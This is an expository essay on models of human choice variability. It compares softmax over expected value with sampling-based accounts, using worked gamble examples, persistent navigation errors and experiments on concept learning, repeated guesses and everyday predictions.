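Suppose a chooser values every point equally, imagines k plays of a gamble and takes it if the average is above 3, tossing a coin if it is exactly 3. For the frequent-win gamble (an 80% chance of 4 points), more than three-quarters of the imagined plays have to be wins. For the rare-win gamble, a single win is enough as long as k is 10 or less, because 32/10 is 3.2. With 11 plays, one win averages only 2.9, so the chooser needs two. The binomial distribution gives the chance of gambling:

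| Imagined plays | Frequent-win gamble | Rare-win gamble |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 10% |
| 5 | 74% | 41% |
| 10 | 68% | 65% |
| 11 | 62% | 30% |
| 100 | 89% | 55% |

Softmax over expected value gives both gambles the same probability at any β. A β of about 5.2 reproduces the 74% for the frequent-win gamble, but the 41% for the rare-win gamble would require a β of −1.8, which describes someone who prefers lower expected value. With any positive β, softmax chooses the option with the higher expected value more than half the time, whereas a person who draws few samples can choose the worse option more than half the time.

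The two gambles look almost alike at ten samples, so an experiment with a single pair of options could easily miss the difference.

### The value gap divided by the spread

With many samples, a simple formula describes the sampler's choices. By the central limit theorem, the average of k imagined plays approximately follows a normal distribution around the expected value, with the standard deviation of a single play divided by √k. The chance that it beats a sure amount is then

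P(gamble) ≈ Φ(√k × (expected value − sure amount) / standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. In softmax, the value gap alone determines the choice. Here it's the gap divided by the spread of the payoffs.

The gap is the same for both gambles, but the rare-win gamble has six times the standard deviation (9.6 points against 1.6). At k = 100, the formula gives 89% for the frequent-win gamble and 58% for the rare-win gamble, close to the exact 89% and 55%. The chooser would need 3,600 samples to choose the rare-win gamble as reliably as the frequent-win gamble with 100.

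Something similar happens if the chooser decides when to stop sampling. Suppose they add up how much each imagined play wins or loses relative to the sure 3, and stop when the total reaches a gain or loss of 100 points. They then take the frequent-win gamble almost every time and the rare-win gamble about 60% of the time. The drift-diffusion formula approximates this as a softmax choice with β inversely proportional to the gamble's variance, so β is about 78 for the frequent-win gamble and 2.2 for the rare-win gamble.

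The normal approximation is poor for small samples, especially of lopsided gambles. At k = 1 it gives 55% and 51%, but the true figures are 80% and 10%. Like softmax, it always gives the option with the higher expected value a better-than-even chance, so it misses the cases in which sampling and softmax differ most.

Busemeyer (1985), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, tested whether the spread of payoffs affects choices. Six students each spent fifteen one-hour sessions choosing between a sure payoff of −3, 0 or +3 cents and an uncertain one. The uncertain payoffs averaged zero and followed a normal distribution, with a standard deviation of 5 cents under one label and 50 cents under another. The students learned these distributions only by seeing, after each choice, what the uncertain option would have paid. They had one, two or three seconds to choose.

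Softmax belongs to a large class of models that give each option one value, whatever the alternative is. If a wider spread makes the uncertain option less attractive against a sure gain, these models imply that it must also be less attractive against a sure loss. In a sampling model, a wider spread makes the comparison harder and pushes choices towards fifty-fifty, so the uncertain option should become more popular against +3 and less popular against −3. All six students showed this pattern, and it also appeared when they rated the strength of their preferences at the end.

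More time improved the students' choices only when the spread was narrow. With the narrow spread, they took the option with the higher average 88.5% of the time when they had one second, 92.0% with two and 93.7% with three. With the wide spread, they took it 67.6% of the time with one second, 63.3% with two and 59.3% with three. This is surprising because a sampler who recalls more payoffs when given more time should improve in both conditions.

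Under the normal approximation, the narrow-spread results imply that the students recalled about four payoffs in one second and six or seven in three. With the wide spread, the same numbers of samples predict an accuracy of only 55% to 56%, so the students began well above the prediction and came down towards it. Busemeyer suggests that they initially favoured the sure option when it was a gain and avoided it when it was a loss, and that this tendency faded with time. The tendency happened to be correct in this experiment. If this explanation is right, the results support sampling, but they also show that people use information unrelated to their samples.

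### Same samples for every option, or separate ones

When both options are uncertain, it matters whether the chooser judges them on the same samples. The relevant spread is that of the difference between their payoffs, which has the variance

variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

If the chooser imagines one state of the world and considers both options' payoffs in it, payoffs that rise and fall together are easy to compare because their shared variation cancels out. If the chooser imagines a separate state for each option, the covariance between the payoffs does not affect the comparison.

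Game-theoretic models of sampling differ in whether a player evaluates every action from the same sample or draws a separate sample for each. In Osawa (2026), *Sampling Logit Equilibrium and Endogenous Payoff Distortion*, a player observes k opponents and uses that sample to estimate the payoff of every action. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (2020) studies a procedure in which a player tries each action k times, each time against a new opponent, and then adopts the action with the highest average payoff.

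The difference shows when one option is better in every event. Suppose option W pays 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails, and option D pays 11 for heads and 1 for tails. A chooser who imagines one toss and applies it to both options always takes D, because D pays a point more either way. A chooser who imagines a separate toss for each option takes W when the tosses are heads for W and tails for D, which happens 25% of the time. With five separate tosses for each option, the chance of taking W rises to 38%.

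Now suppose W pays its 10 points on tails instead. Each option's odds and payoffs stay the same, but a chooser who imagines a single toss now takes W whenever it comes up tails, which is half the time. Softmax over expected value gives the same choice probabilities in all of these cases, with D chosen 73% of the time at β = 1.

The same thing can happen in the prisoner's dilemma, in which defecting earns more than cooperating whatever the other player does. A player who judges both actions against the same opponents always defects, but one who tries each action once, against a different opponent each time, will sometimes meet a cooperator when cooperating and a defector when defecting, and conclude that cooperating earns more. If half the population cooperates, this happens a quarter of the time.

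*Conflict and the Stochastic-Dominance Principle of Decision Making* compared pairs of gambles in which one option was better overall in the same way that D is better than W. It reports that people often chose the worse option when the two payoffs moved in opposite directions, but never when they moved together. A model in which each option's value depends only on its own payoffs and probabilities can't explain this, but sampling shared events can. In one version of the experiment, though, people chose the worse option at most about 10% of the time, which is probably too rarely for people deciding from a single imagined event.

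Sampling doesn't explain every choice of a worse gamble. People also choose one when its description makes it hard to see that it is worse, and *Surprisingly robust violations of stochastic dominance despite splitting training* (Quispe-Torreblanca, Stewart and Birnbaum, 2025) reports that they keep doing so after training. In some of these pairs, most people pick the worse gamble. Neither softmax over expected value nor unbiased samples drawn separately for each option can produce that majority, so these mistakes probably come from how people read the gambles.

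### Copies and near-copies

Softmax is known to handle copies of an existing option badly. *LESS is More* (2020), a paper on predicting human behaviour, gives the example of someone who is equally likely to go left or right. If the model lists two more paths on the right that closely resemble the existing one, softmax gives each of the four paths a probability of 0.25. The predicted chance of going left then falls from 0.5 to 0.25, although the decision is essentially the same.

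A driver who samples traffic states avoids this problem if each sampled state applies to every route. Listing three lanes of the tunnel as separate routes then changes nothing, because the lanes are equally fast in every sampled state, and the driver still takes the bridge whenever it is faster in the sample. But if the driver samples traffic separately for each lane, each lane gets its own chance of looking fast, and the share of trips over the bridge falls to 25%, as under softmax. Reusing the same samples for later turns can also make errors persist.

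Options that merely resemble each other have a similar effect. In *Survey of decision field theory*, Busemeyer and Diederich (2002) calculate an example using a model in which attention moves at random between the features of the options. Option A scores 5 on one feature and 1 on the other, and option C scores 1 and 5. Attention goes to the first feature 60% of the time. If the chooser decides quickly, the model predicts that 58% of choices go to A and 42% to C. Adding option B, which scores 4.9 and 1.1, reduces A's share to 31% but C's only to 40%, making C the most popular option. Softmax fitted to the original pair predicts that C would fall to 27%, because in softmax the new option takes choices from A and C in proportion to their shares.

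C keeps its share when B is added because whatever makes A attractive at a given moment also makes B attractive, so A and B mostly compete with each other. With a higher decision threshold, C's predicted share is 31% without B and 29% with it.

Shared samples may also explain the results of Mezzadri and Woodford's number-averaging experiment, in which people were right 74% of the time when numbers of similar size appeared together and 52% to 53% of the time otherwise. Someone who remembered a few pairs at random and compared the two numbers in each would find matched pairs easier because their differences vary less. By a rough calculation, a person who remembered six pairs would be right about 75% of the time with matched numbers and about 55% of the time with mismatched ones.

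Mezzadri and Woodford instead fitted models in which the comparison of each pair is noisier when the two numbers are far apart, and models in which large differences count for more or less than they should. The second kind best described a group of roughly half the participants. In the other group, the first kind fitted many people better, and models that combined the two did best overall. The experiment therefore doesn't show that people forget some of the pairs.

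### Larger payoffs, rare prizes and longer thought

If an experimenter triples every payoff, choices under softmax over expected value become less variable. At β = 5, the chance of taking the frequent-win gamble rises from 73% to 95%, because the gap in expected value grows from 0.2 to 0.6 points. A sampler's choices don't change, because every imagined payoff triples along with the sure amount, and whichever was larger before is still larger.

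Changing only the rare prize has the opposite effect. If the 32 points become 320, the gamble's expected value is 32, and softmax predicts that people take it almost every time. But someone who imagines one play still takes it only 10% of the time, or 41% if they imagine five. However large the prize, someone who samples fairly can't take the gamble more often than they imagine winning it at least once.

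This conclusion depends on the samples being unbiased. If a chooser draws one utility-weighted sample, as Lieder and colleagues propose, raising the prize from 32 to 320 points increases the chance of imagining a win from 52% to 92%. Biased sampling can therefore make people sensitive to the size of rare prizes, which unbiased sampling of a few cases can't.

Drawing more samples can also make a sampler's choices worse. The sampler chooses the rare-win gamble 65% of the time with ten samples but 30% with eleven, because one imagined win is no longer enough. A similar drop occurs later, from 64% with 21 samples to 38% with 22. The rate for the frequent-win gamble falls more gradually, from 80% with one sample to 62% with eleven, and by the normal approximation returns to 80% at about 45 samples.

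These sudden drops would be hard to see in real data, since people are unlikely to take the same number of samples each time. Someone who draws anywhere from 8 to 14 samples, each number equally often, takes the rare-win gamble 47% of the time. The more gradual changes should be easier to detect. Going from one sample to five makes the chooser less likely to take the frequent-win gamble but more likely to take the rare-win one.

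Softmax can't produce this pattern by changing its noise over time. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) models deliberation as a softmax process with fixed values, a fixed initial bias towards some options and noise that varies over time. As the noise falls, the odds of choosing the higher-valued option can only improve. Both gambles have the same advantage over the sure amount, so the probabilities of choosing them should rise or fall together, even if their initial biases differ.

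For a chooser who values every point equally, the predictions compare as follows:

| Change to the choice | Softmax over expected value | k samples, shared by all options | k samples, separate for each option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triple every payoff | Takes the better option more often | No change | No change |
| Spread a gamble's payoffs more widely around the same average | No change | Usually closer to fifty-fifty | Usually closer to fifty-fifty |
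| Make one option better in every event | Takes it more often, but not always | Always takes it | Sometimes rejects it |
| Add a copy of one option | All other options lose share | Other options keep their share | Other options lose share |
| Raise a rare prize | Takes the gamble more often | Gambles no more often than it samples a win | Gambles no more often than it samples a win |
| Think longer | Takes the better option more often | Can get worse before it improves | Can get worse before it improves |

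The last row treats longer thought as a higher β in softmax and a larger k in sampling.

### How far a patched softmax can go

Many economists apply softmax to utility rather than expected value, often with a concave utility function, and let the noise depend on the options. These changes can fix many of the failures above.

Someone who decides by imagining one play takes the frequent-win gamble 80% of the time and the rare-win gamble 10% of the time. Softmax gives the same percentages if the utility of x points is x^0.939 and β is 10.3. An observer who fitted this curved utility function would conclude that the chooser slightly dislikes risk, although the chooser values every point equally.

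The fitted softmax curve stops matching the sampler when the payoffs change. If every payoff triples, the softmax rule predicts 98% for the frequent-win gamble and 0.2% for the rare-win gamble, but the sampler still takes them 80% and 10% of the time. If only the rare prize doubles, to 64 points, the rule predicts the person will almost always gamble, but the sampler still gambles 10% of the time. To match the sampler, the researcher would have to fit a new curve for each set of payoffs and each amount of thinking time.

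If β can depend on the options, a lower β for gambles with a wide spread reproduces Busemeyer's crossover and can cancel the effect of tripling the payoffs. But Sung and Wincelberg (2026) point out in *Risk Aversion Reversals* that, however the noise varies, such models still predict that people will choose the option with the higher utility more than half the time. With utility equal to points, no value of β gives a 90% rejection rate for the rare-win gamble.

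A softmax model with both patches can fit almost any list of choices between two options, but it needs a rule for β before it can predict a new choice. The obvious rule, dividing by the spread of the payoffs and letting β grow with thinking time, is the normal approximation to sampling. A softmax model that uses this rule therefore gets its predictions from the sampling theory it is meant to replace.

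Sung and Wincelberg identify a further problem with common utility curves. In their example, Anne is more risk-averse than Bob and her choices are less noisy. When each chooses between a sure $8 and an even chance of $4 or $12, the model predicts that Anne takes the safe option 60% of the time and Bob 57%. If every amount triples, it predicts 62% for Anne and 65% for Bob, so Anne now appears less risk-averse than Bob. They prove that, for the two most widely used families of utility curves, such reversals arise whatever form the noise takes, even if it varies from choice to choice, as long as it varies smoothly. They recommend other families of curves without this problem, so it is a fault of particular curves rather than of softmax in general.

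Sampling avoids these reversals when one option is a sure amount and both people take the same number of samples. Any set of k samples is a small gamble with k equally likely outcomes. If Anne prefers that small gamble to the sure amount, Bob does too, because he is less risk-averse. Bob therefore gambles at least as often as Anne at any stakes. However, very small samples can hide differences between people. Anne and Bob would both take this gamble half the time if they imagined one play, and a quarter of the time if they imagined two.

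Softmax with adjusted payoffs works best when people take many samples and also have some softmax noise. Osawa shows that it then closely approximates their behaviour. The adjustment includes a "variance premium" that favours options whose estimated payoffs vary more than those of their rivals. Suppose three options are equally good on average, but only one has an uncertain payoff. Ordinary softmax gives each a third of the choices. If the typical error in estimating the uncertain option is 1/β, that option gets about 36%. The approximation requires the sampling noise to be small compared with the softmax noise. Osawa also cites experiments with repeated games in which models with sampling often fitted people's play better than models with softmax noise alone.

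Softmax is harder to adjust to fit the coin example. Options D and W each have the same payoffs and probabilities whether they both pay out on heads or on opposite sides of the coin. To match a chooser who imagines one toss, β would have to be infinite when the payoffs move together and zero when they move in opposite directions. Any measure of either option by itself is the same in both cases, so the model has to include how the payoffs line up across events. Random-utility models can do this by correlating the random terms added to the options' values, but then they no longer give the softmax formula.

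Sampling models also need an extra assumption to explain the effect of stakes. If people draw a fixed number of fair samples, tripling the stakes should have no effect, but people in better-paid experiments came closer to always choosing the likelier option. One can assume that people think longer when more is at stake, but the model then needs a rule for how much longer, just as softmax needs a rule for β.

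## Errors that persist across several actions

Sampling and softmax can predict the same probabilities for a single choice but very different patterns over a series of choices. If softmax adds independent noise at each step, a mistake at one step doesn't make a mistake at the next more likely. But a person who samples one mistaken hypothesis or plan and acts on it will repeat the mistake until they sample again.

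### Ten steps down the wrong corridor

Suppose an office has a kitchen at the end of its left corridor and a printer at the end of its right one. An observer thinks a chooser is equally likely to want either, then sees the chooser take ten steps in a row down the left corridor.

Suppose first that the observer assumes softmax at every step, with a 10% chance each time of stepping away from the goal. Someone who wants the kitchen takes all ten steps toward it with probability 0.9^10, or about 0.35. Someone who wants the printer takes the same ten steps with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. Each step multiplies the odds in favour of the kitchen by nine, so ten steps multiply them by 9^10, or about 3.5 billion.

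Suppose instead that the chooser recalls the layout, gets it the wrong way round one time in five, and walks to the end without reconsidering. People who want the kitchen go left 80% of the time, and people who want the printer go left 20% of the time. After a first step to the left, the odds are four to one that the person wants the kitchen, and the other nine steps add no evidence, because anyone who starts down the left corridor finishes it.

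| Steps seen | Fresh slip at every step | One plan, never reconsidered | Plan redrawn with 10% probability before each further step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 2 | 81 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4.3 to 1 |
| 5 | 59,049 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 5.2 to 1 |
| 10 | 3.5 billion to 1 | 4 to 1 | 7.1 to 1 |

The chooser in the last column sometimes recalls the layout afresh and may turn back, so carrying on is only weak evidence that the kitchen lies ahead. Slips matter little once the chooser has a plan. If the chooser in the middle column also slips 10% of the time at each step, the odds after ten steps are still four to one, because ten slips in a row are too rare to matter. Taking three samples of the layout and following the majority lowers the chance of a wrong plan to 10.4%, which raises the odds only to 8.6 to one. Models in which the amount of planning before acting varies at random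 (a random search budget) can produce lasting mistakes in a similar way.

Lowering the inverse temperature doesn't solve the softmax observer's problem. To bring the odds after ten steps down to four to one, the chance of a slip would have to be about 46.5% at every step. The observer would then expect only about one in 500 people who want the kitchen to walk straight down the left corridor.

### One rule for every question

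Group averages can't show whether people hold on to one sampled idea. *A Rational Analysis of Rule-Based Concept Learning* (Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2008) revisited a 1994 experiment by Nosofsky, Palmeri and McKinley in which people learned to sort objects into categories A and B. Each object had four features, each coded as 0 or 1. People studied five examples of A and four of B, then also sorted seven new objects.

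No single feature sorts all nine examples correctly. The rules "A if the first feature is 0" and "A if the third feature is 0" each get seven right. Goodman and colleagues modelled an ideal learner who considers every logical rule of this kind, assumes before seeing the examples that simpler rules are more probable, and allows for a few exceptions. The probability the learner gave to an object belonging to A closely matched the share of people who put it there (R² = 0.98).

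Two different groups of people would produce this match. In the first, each person weighs all the rules and, for each object separately, says "A" with the resulting probability. In the second, each person draws one rule from the posterior and applies it to every object. The two single-feature rules disagree on four of the seven new objects. If these were the only rules and equally probable, the two groups would say "A" equally often on each object, but the first would give 16 different patterns of answers, each about 6% of the time, and the second only two, each half the time.

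The actual patterns were much closer to those of the second group. A model in which each person's answers are independent explained only 24% of the variation in how often each pattern occurred, even though it used the exact group average for each object. A model in which each person applies one sampled rule, with a 9% chance of a slip on each answer, explained 85%. Vul and colleagues use this result as one of their main examples of people deciding from one or a few samples.

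The result is strong evidence that people apply one rule throughout, but weaker evidence that they draw it from the posterior. RULEX, an earlier model of how people form rules, explained 86% of the variation, though it used more adjustable parameters. Goodman and colleagues leave open how each person arrives at a rule.

They also ran a new experiment with 47 students and drawings of amoebas that varied in seven features. Students briefly studied a few members and two non-members of a made-up species, then sorted all 128 possible amoebas without feedback. One student saw three members and two non-members for 15 seconds. A rule based on the first feature would have sorted all five correctly, but 97% of the student's answers followed a rule based on the fifth feature, which gets one of the five wrong. For another student, the best-fitting rule matched only 88% of the answers.

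These experiments don't show that the same person would have used a different rule on another day. A student who always notices one feature first would also apply one rule 128 times, without any sampling. Testing whether a person's rule changes requires asking the same person again.

### Asking the same person twice

Vul and Pashler (2008) asked people eight questions with percentages as answers, such as what share of the world's airports are in the United States. Some were then unexpectedly asked for a second, different guess immediately, and others were asked for one three weeks later. Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with psychology students in Leuven after registering their plan. In both groups of both studies, the average of a person's two guesses was more accurate than either guess.

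| Group | People | Squared error, first guess | Squared error, second guess | Squared error, average of both | Overlap of errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, immediately | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 0.70 |
| Original, after three weeks | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 0.55 |
| Replication, immediately | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 0.80 |
| Replication, after three weeks | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 0.69 |

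The last column follows from the other figures. If M₁ and M₂ are the mean squared errors of the two guesses and C is the average product of the two errors, the mean squared error of their average is

(M₁ + M₂ + 2C) / 4

Dividing C by √(M₁ × M₂) gives the overlap, which is 0 if the two errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. In the original experiment, averaging two immediate guesses cut the squared error to 508, but it would have cut it to 298 if the errors had been unrelated. So more than half of the error persists from one guess to the next, and the rest changes.

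Vul and colleagues describe the errors in such repeated guesses as independent, like independent samples. This can still be true if it means that each guess varies independently around what the person believes. Someone who thinks American airports are rarer than they are will guess too low most of the time, even if they draw a new sample for each guess. The overlap between a person's errors therefore reflects both mistaken beliefs and any tendency to reuse a sample.

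The effect of delay could distinguish between the two. A person who sampled afresh from unchanged beliefs would show the same overlap after three weeks as after a few minutes. The overlap was lower after three weeks in both experiments, which suggests that the first sample lingers for a while. But the evidence is mixed. In the original experiment, averaging improved on the first guess by 47 points immediately and by 95 after three weeks, a significant difference. In the replication, the gains were 48 and 50. When the gain was measured against the second guess instead, the delay made a significant difference only in the replication.

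The second guesses were also less accurate than the first in all four groups, though the difference for immediate second guesses in the replication was small and uncertain. Two independent draws from the same beliefs should be equally accurate on average. The instruction to give a different answer may explain the lower accuracy, because it prevents people from repeating their first answer even if they would have drawn it again.

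Repeated judgments also seem to vary enough for combining them to help when the answer isn't a number. *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad* reports that combining several decisions by the same observer improves performance at matching unfamiliar faces. In one of its experiments, people did the same matching task three times in a single session.

### When people drop a hypothesis

If people keep a sample for a while before replacing it, a theory of persistence needs a rule for when they replace it. In *Win-Stay, Lose-Sample*, Bonawitz, Denison and colleagues (2014) propose a rule for a person who holds a single hypothesis. After each new observation, the person keeps the hypothesis with a probability equal to the likelihood of the observation under it. Otherwise, they draw a new hypothesis from the updated posterior, and may draw the same one again.

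In their main example, a block of unknown colour goes on a machine. Red blocks turn the machine on five times out of six, green blocks three times and blue blocks once. Suppose all colours are equally probable at first and a person guesses red. If the machine stays off, the person keeps this guess with probability 1/6 and otherwise draws a new one from the posterior. Red has a posterior probability of 1/9, so the person says "red" again 26% of the time, compared with 11% if they drew a new sample after every observation. If the machine turns on, the person says "red" again 93% of the time, compared with 56%.

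Even so, a large group of such people always matches the posterior. Suppose that a share P(h) of the group holds each hypothesis h, in proportion to its probability, and that an observation has probability L(h) if h is true. Let Z be the sum of P(h) × L(h) over all hypotheses. By Bayes' rule, the share who hold h and keep it, P(h) × L(h), equals Z times the posterior probability of h. A further share of 1 − Z redraw, and h receives its posterior probability's worth of them. Adding the two gives

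Z × posterior + (1 − Z) × posterior = posterior

People who keep their hypotheses and people who redraw every time therefore produce the same group averages, but they change their answers at different rates. Bonawitz and colleagues asked 60 adults and 37 young children how red and yellow blocks would affect each other when they touched. There were 16 possible answers, and one demonstration ruled out 12 of them. Of the 20 adults whose first answer was still possible, 3 (15%) changed it, whereas redrawing every time predicts that 62% would. Of the 15 children whose first answer was still possible, 2 (13%) changed it, against a prediction of 42%. Under win-stay, lose-sample, nobody in either group should have changed, since the evidence fitted their answer perfectly. Some of those who did may have forgotten their first answer, or doubted that the blocks always behaved the same way.

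In a second experiment, people guessed a block's colour before and after each of four tries on the machine. Win-stay, lose-sample fitted the adults' changes much better than fresh sampling did. The reverse was true for 40 preschool children, who changed their minds more often. Bonawitz and colleagues suspected that when the same adult repeatedly asks a child the same question, the child concludes that the earlier answer was wrong. They then tested 40 other children with a new adult for each try, and win-stay, lose-sample fitted better. This supports their explanation, but it also means that who asks can affect how long a hypothesis seems to last.

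Fresh sampling is also a weak alternative to test against, because its predictions assume that everyone starts with the same probabilities, which the researchers estimated from the whole group's first guesses. As with the cake estimates, the spread in those guesses could also come from people who hold different opinions and each report the answer they think most likely. Such people would rarely change their answer after seeing evidence that fits it. The experiments show that successive answers depend on each other, but they don't rule out this explanation.

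People also don't appear to forget the earlier evidence when they redraw. In a further test with 20 adults, the machine turned on eight times, stayed off twice and turned on twice more. More than 90% kept saying "red" through the two failures. A version of the rule in which people remember only the last two observations did not fit the answers at all. Under the full rule, people hold only one hypothesis at a time, but they must still be able to draw from a posterior based on everything they have seen.

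In the corridor, this rule makes a wrong plan last as long as nothing contradicts it. Blank walls fit every plan equally well, so they give the chooser no reason to redraw. Suppose that halfway down the left corridor a sign says that the printer is the other way, and that one such sign in ten is wrong. Someone looking for the printer there keeps the plan with probability 0.1, and if they redraw, they have only a 2.7% chance of drawing the left corridor again. In total, about 12% of them continue, whereas people who want the kitchen have no reason to stop. Walking past the sign therefore raises the odds that someone wants the kitchen from 4 to 1 to about 32 to 1, far more than any number of steps along blank walls would.

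### Softmax over whole plans

Softmax need not apply to one step at a time. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, describes the standard model of imperfect human behaviour as one in which the probability of a whole trajectory falls exponentially with its cost. If a person chooses a whole trajectory at once, a bad choice should affect every step.

This doesn't by itself make mistakes last. If a path's cost is the sum of its steps' costs, its weight exp(−β × cost) is a product with one factor per step. Each wrong step in the corridor adds two steps to the path, one in and one back, which multiplies the path's weight by the same small factor. If that factor is 1/9, a path that goes ten steps in has about one 3.5-billionth of the weight of the direct route. Lerner proposes letting β vary with the situation. A low β in the left corridor would make wrong steps there more common,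 but people who wanted the kitchen would then dither there too.

Softmax produces lasting mistakes if the chooser picks from a short list of complete plans, such as walking to the end of one corridor or the other, or from a set of policies, which are rules that give an action for each situation. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, propose a model of the second kind, which links a person's choices over time. The observer starts with a softmax distribution over policies and updates it while watching the person act. They report that it predicts people's behaviour as well as models trained to imitate people do, with far less data.

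With the right β, a softmax over two plans gives the same odds of four to one. But, as in single choices, softmax makes worse mistakes rarer. If the corridors are ten steps long, going the wrong way adds 20 steps, and with a β of 0.069 per step, 20% of choosers go wrong. With the same β, the share falls to 6% if the corridors are twice as long and rises to 33% if they are half as long. If people instead recall the layout once and trust it, the share stays at 20% whatever the length, unless they think harder before a longer walk.

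The category-learning data also count against one kind of softmax over whole plans, in which people choose a complete pattern of answers to the seven questions, weighted by how many they expect to get right. The expected number right is a sum over the questions, so this model again reduces to a separate, independent choice for each. The best independent-answers model explained only 24% of the variation in patterns. A softmax over rules fits far better, but with log probabilities as values and a β of 1 it is the same as the one-sample rule.

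When a person samples a mistaken belief, it will affect their other actions too. Someone who thinks the printer is on the left will send a visitor there and look for paper there. A softmax over routes to the printer does not predict the directions they give unless the modeller adds the mistaken belief, which the sampling account already includes.

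## Experiments on where the variability comes from

*Noise in Cognition* (Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three sources of error: sensory noise, computational noise and response noise. Someone who walks down the wrong corridor, for example, may have misread a sign, worked out the route badly, or known the way and turned the wrong way by accident. Softmax choice is usually interpreted as putting all the noise in the response, while sampling models put it in the computation. Several other theories also put noise in the computation, so finding computational noise doesn't show that people are sampling. Researchers who collect only one answer from each person can also mistake differences between people for variation within one person.

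### The cake question

Griffiths and Tenenbaum (2006) first asked the cake question in *Optimal Predictions in Everyday Cognition*. They gave two groups of undergraduates, one of 208 and one of 142, a question on each of five topics. A typical question was how much a film would earn in total if it had earned $40 million so far. Each question had five versions with different starting numbers, and each student saw one version of each. After dropping unusable answers, the researchers had 126 to 197 answers per topic, or roughly 25 to 40 per version.

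The best guess depends on how the totals are distributed. Most films earn little and a few earn fortunes, and for the distribution that fits film earnings, the best guess is about 1.5 times what the film has earned so far. Life spans follow a bell curve, so the best guess is about 75 for both a man of 18 and a man of 39. The reigns of pharaohs follow a third distribution, for which the best guess adds a fixed number of years to the reign so far. The students' median answers followed all three patterns. Their guesses for pharaohs were too high, but 35 other students estimated a typical reign at 30 years, which is longer than the true figure. An ideal reasoner with that belief would add 12.4 years instead of 6.5, which is close to the students' answers.

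A median doesn't show how any one student reached an answer. Vul and colleagues found that the spread of the answers roughly matched the posterior, but each student answered only once on each topic, so the whole spread could come from students knowing different things about films.

Mozer, Pashler and Homaei (2008) asked how little each student would need to know to produce these results. In their model, a person remembers just two cases, such as cakes that took 40 and 60 minutes. Asked about a cake that has been in the oven for 45 minutes, the person discards the first case as too short and answers 60. If both cases are long enough, the person gives the shorter one. If neither is, the person adds 30% to the time so far.

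For most of the eight quantities, simulated crowds of such people gave median answers closer to the students' than the ideal reasoner's were. The model failed worst when it predicted that a man of 96 would live to 125. Cutting the added share for life spans from 30% to 3% fixed this, though the researchers made the change after seeing the failure. They also checked whether people with so little knowledge would disagree more than the students did. They didn't have the spread of the students' individual answers, so they estimated how much the median would vary if the experiment were repeated. By this estimate, the students' medians varied at least as much as the model's.

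Griffiths and Tenenbaum can therefore conclude that students as a group know a good deal about films and cakes, but not that any one student does. Mozer and colleagues can conclude that two samples per person are enough to explain the medians, but not that people have only two. They say they would have considered a model that needed 20 samples per person much the same as the ideal reasoner, but they consider a model that needs only two to be different.

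The two accounts also predict different sources of choice variability. If people sample from the posterior, each person's answers vary from one time to the next, whereas if they know of only two cakes, each person gives the same answer every time and all the variation is between people.

### Asking each person twenty times

Lewandowsky, Griffiths and Kalish (2009), in *The Wisdom of Individuals*, tested this by asking each of 35 people, recruited at universities in Australia and Louisiana, 20 questions on each of eight quantities, in mixed order. After the first question on a quantity, the number in each new question depended on the person's previous answer. If someone said a cake would take 60 minutes to bake, their next cake question was about one that had been in the oven for a random time between 0 and 60 minutes.

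If a person samples from the posterior, the long-run distribution of their answers is the prior, meaning the probabilities they would give to total baking times before hearing anything about a particular cake. Suppose the answers already follow the prior. Picking a random moment within each answer then produces the cases the person would expect to see if they looked into ovens at random. If the person responds to each case by sampling a new total from the posterior, the new totals also follow the prior. The starting number stops affecting the answers after a while, so the later answers reflect the person's prior.

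A person who remembers only two cases behaves very differently. Suppose they remember cakes that took 40 and 80 minutes to bake. Asked about a cake that has been baking for 70 minutes, they say 80, and they say 80 again if the next question is about 52 minutes. If the question after that is about 33 minutes, they say 40. From then on no question can go above 40 minutes, so they answer 40 every time. In simulations, 94% to 100% of such people had settled on one answer after ten questions for most quantities, and 77% had for films.

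The starting number stopped affecting people's answers within one to four questions. For the six quantities with known true distributions, Lewandowsky and colleagues pooled everyone's last ten answers and compared their spread with each model's predictions. The table gives the typical error in each quantity's own units.

| Quantity | Samples from the posterior | Two fixed cases per person |
|---|---|---|
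| Film earnings ($ million) | 34.6 | 125.2 |
| Length of poems (lines) | 3.6 | 2.9 |
| Life spans (years) | 7.4 | 6.4 |
| Reigns of pharaohs (years) | 3.3 | 16.9 |
| Film running times (minutes) | 10.7 | 18.6 |
| Cake baking times (minutes) | 7.0 | 10.9 |

Sampling did better on four quantities and slightly worse on two. Lewandowsky and colleagues report an average error of 11.1 for sampling and 30.1 for two cases, but this average mixes dollars with lines and minutes, and the films account for most of the gap. Without the films, sampling still has the lower average error, 6.4 compared with 11.1, and the sampling model has no parameters to adjust.

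This is good evidence against the idea that each person relies on the same two cases every time. It is weaker evidence against the idea that people recall a new pair of cases for each question, because they would then never settle on one answer. Lewandowsky and colleagues reply that this version gives up the reason for proposing the model, because someone who can keep recalling new cases must have a large store of them. That is a fair reply about how much people know, but the variation would still come from sampling if people recalled a new pair each time.

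Because the table pools everyone's answers, differences between people could also account for some of the spread. The life-span questions are the best check on this. Someone who knew the true distribution and always gave the middle of the posterior would give answers between about 70 and 90 to all 20 questions. Someone who sampled from the posterior would, about a quarter of the time, say that a 20-year-old man will die before 60. People surely don't disagree by decades about how long men typically live, so a wide spread of answers would have to come from variation within each person. Disagreements of that size are easier to believe for the lengths of pharaohs' reigns. However, life spans are also the quantity for which Vul and colleagues found the students' answers too tightly clustered to fit the sampling account.

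### Lapses and repeated gambles

Choices between gambles allow a rough estimate of how much noise comes from lapses, such as pressing the wrong key or not paying attention. When people choose a second time between the same two gambles of similar expected value, they reverse their choice about 25% of the time, according to a review that Sanborn and colleagues cite. Some of these reversals aren't noise, because people tend to take fewer risks as they repeat a choice. In one analysis that allowed for this drift, more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent. In another study, people were still changing their answers between the 11th and 12th repetitions.

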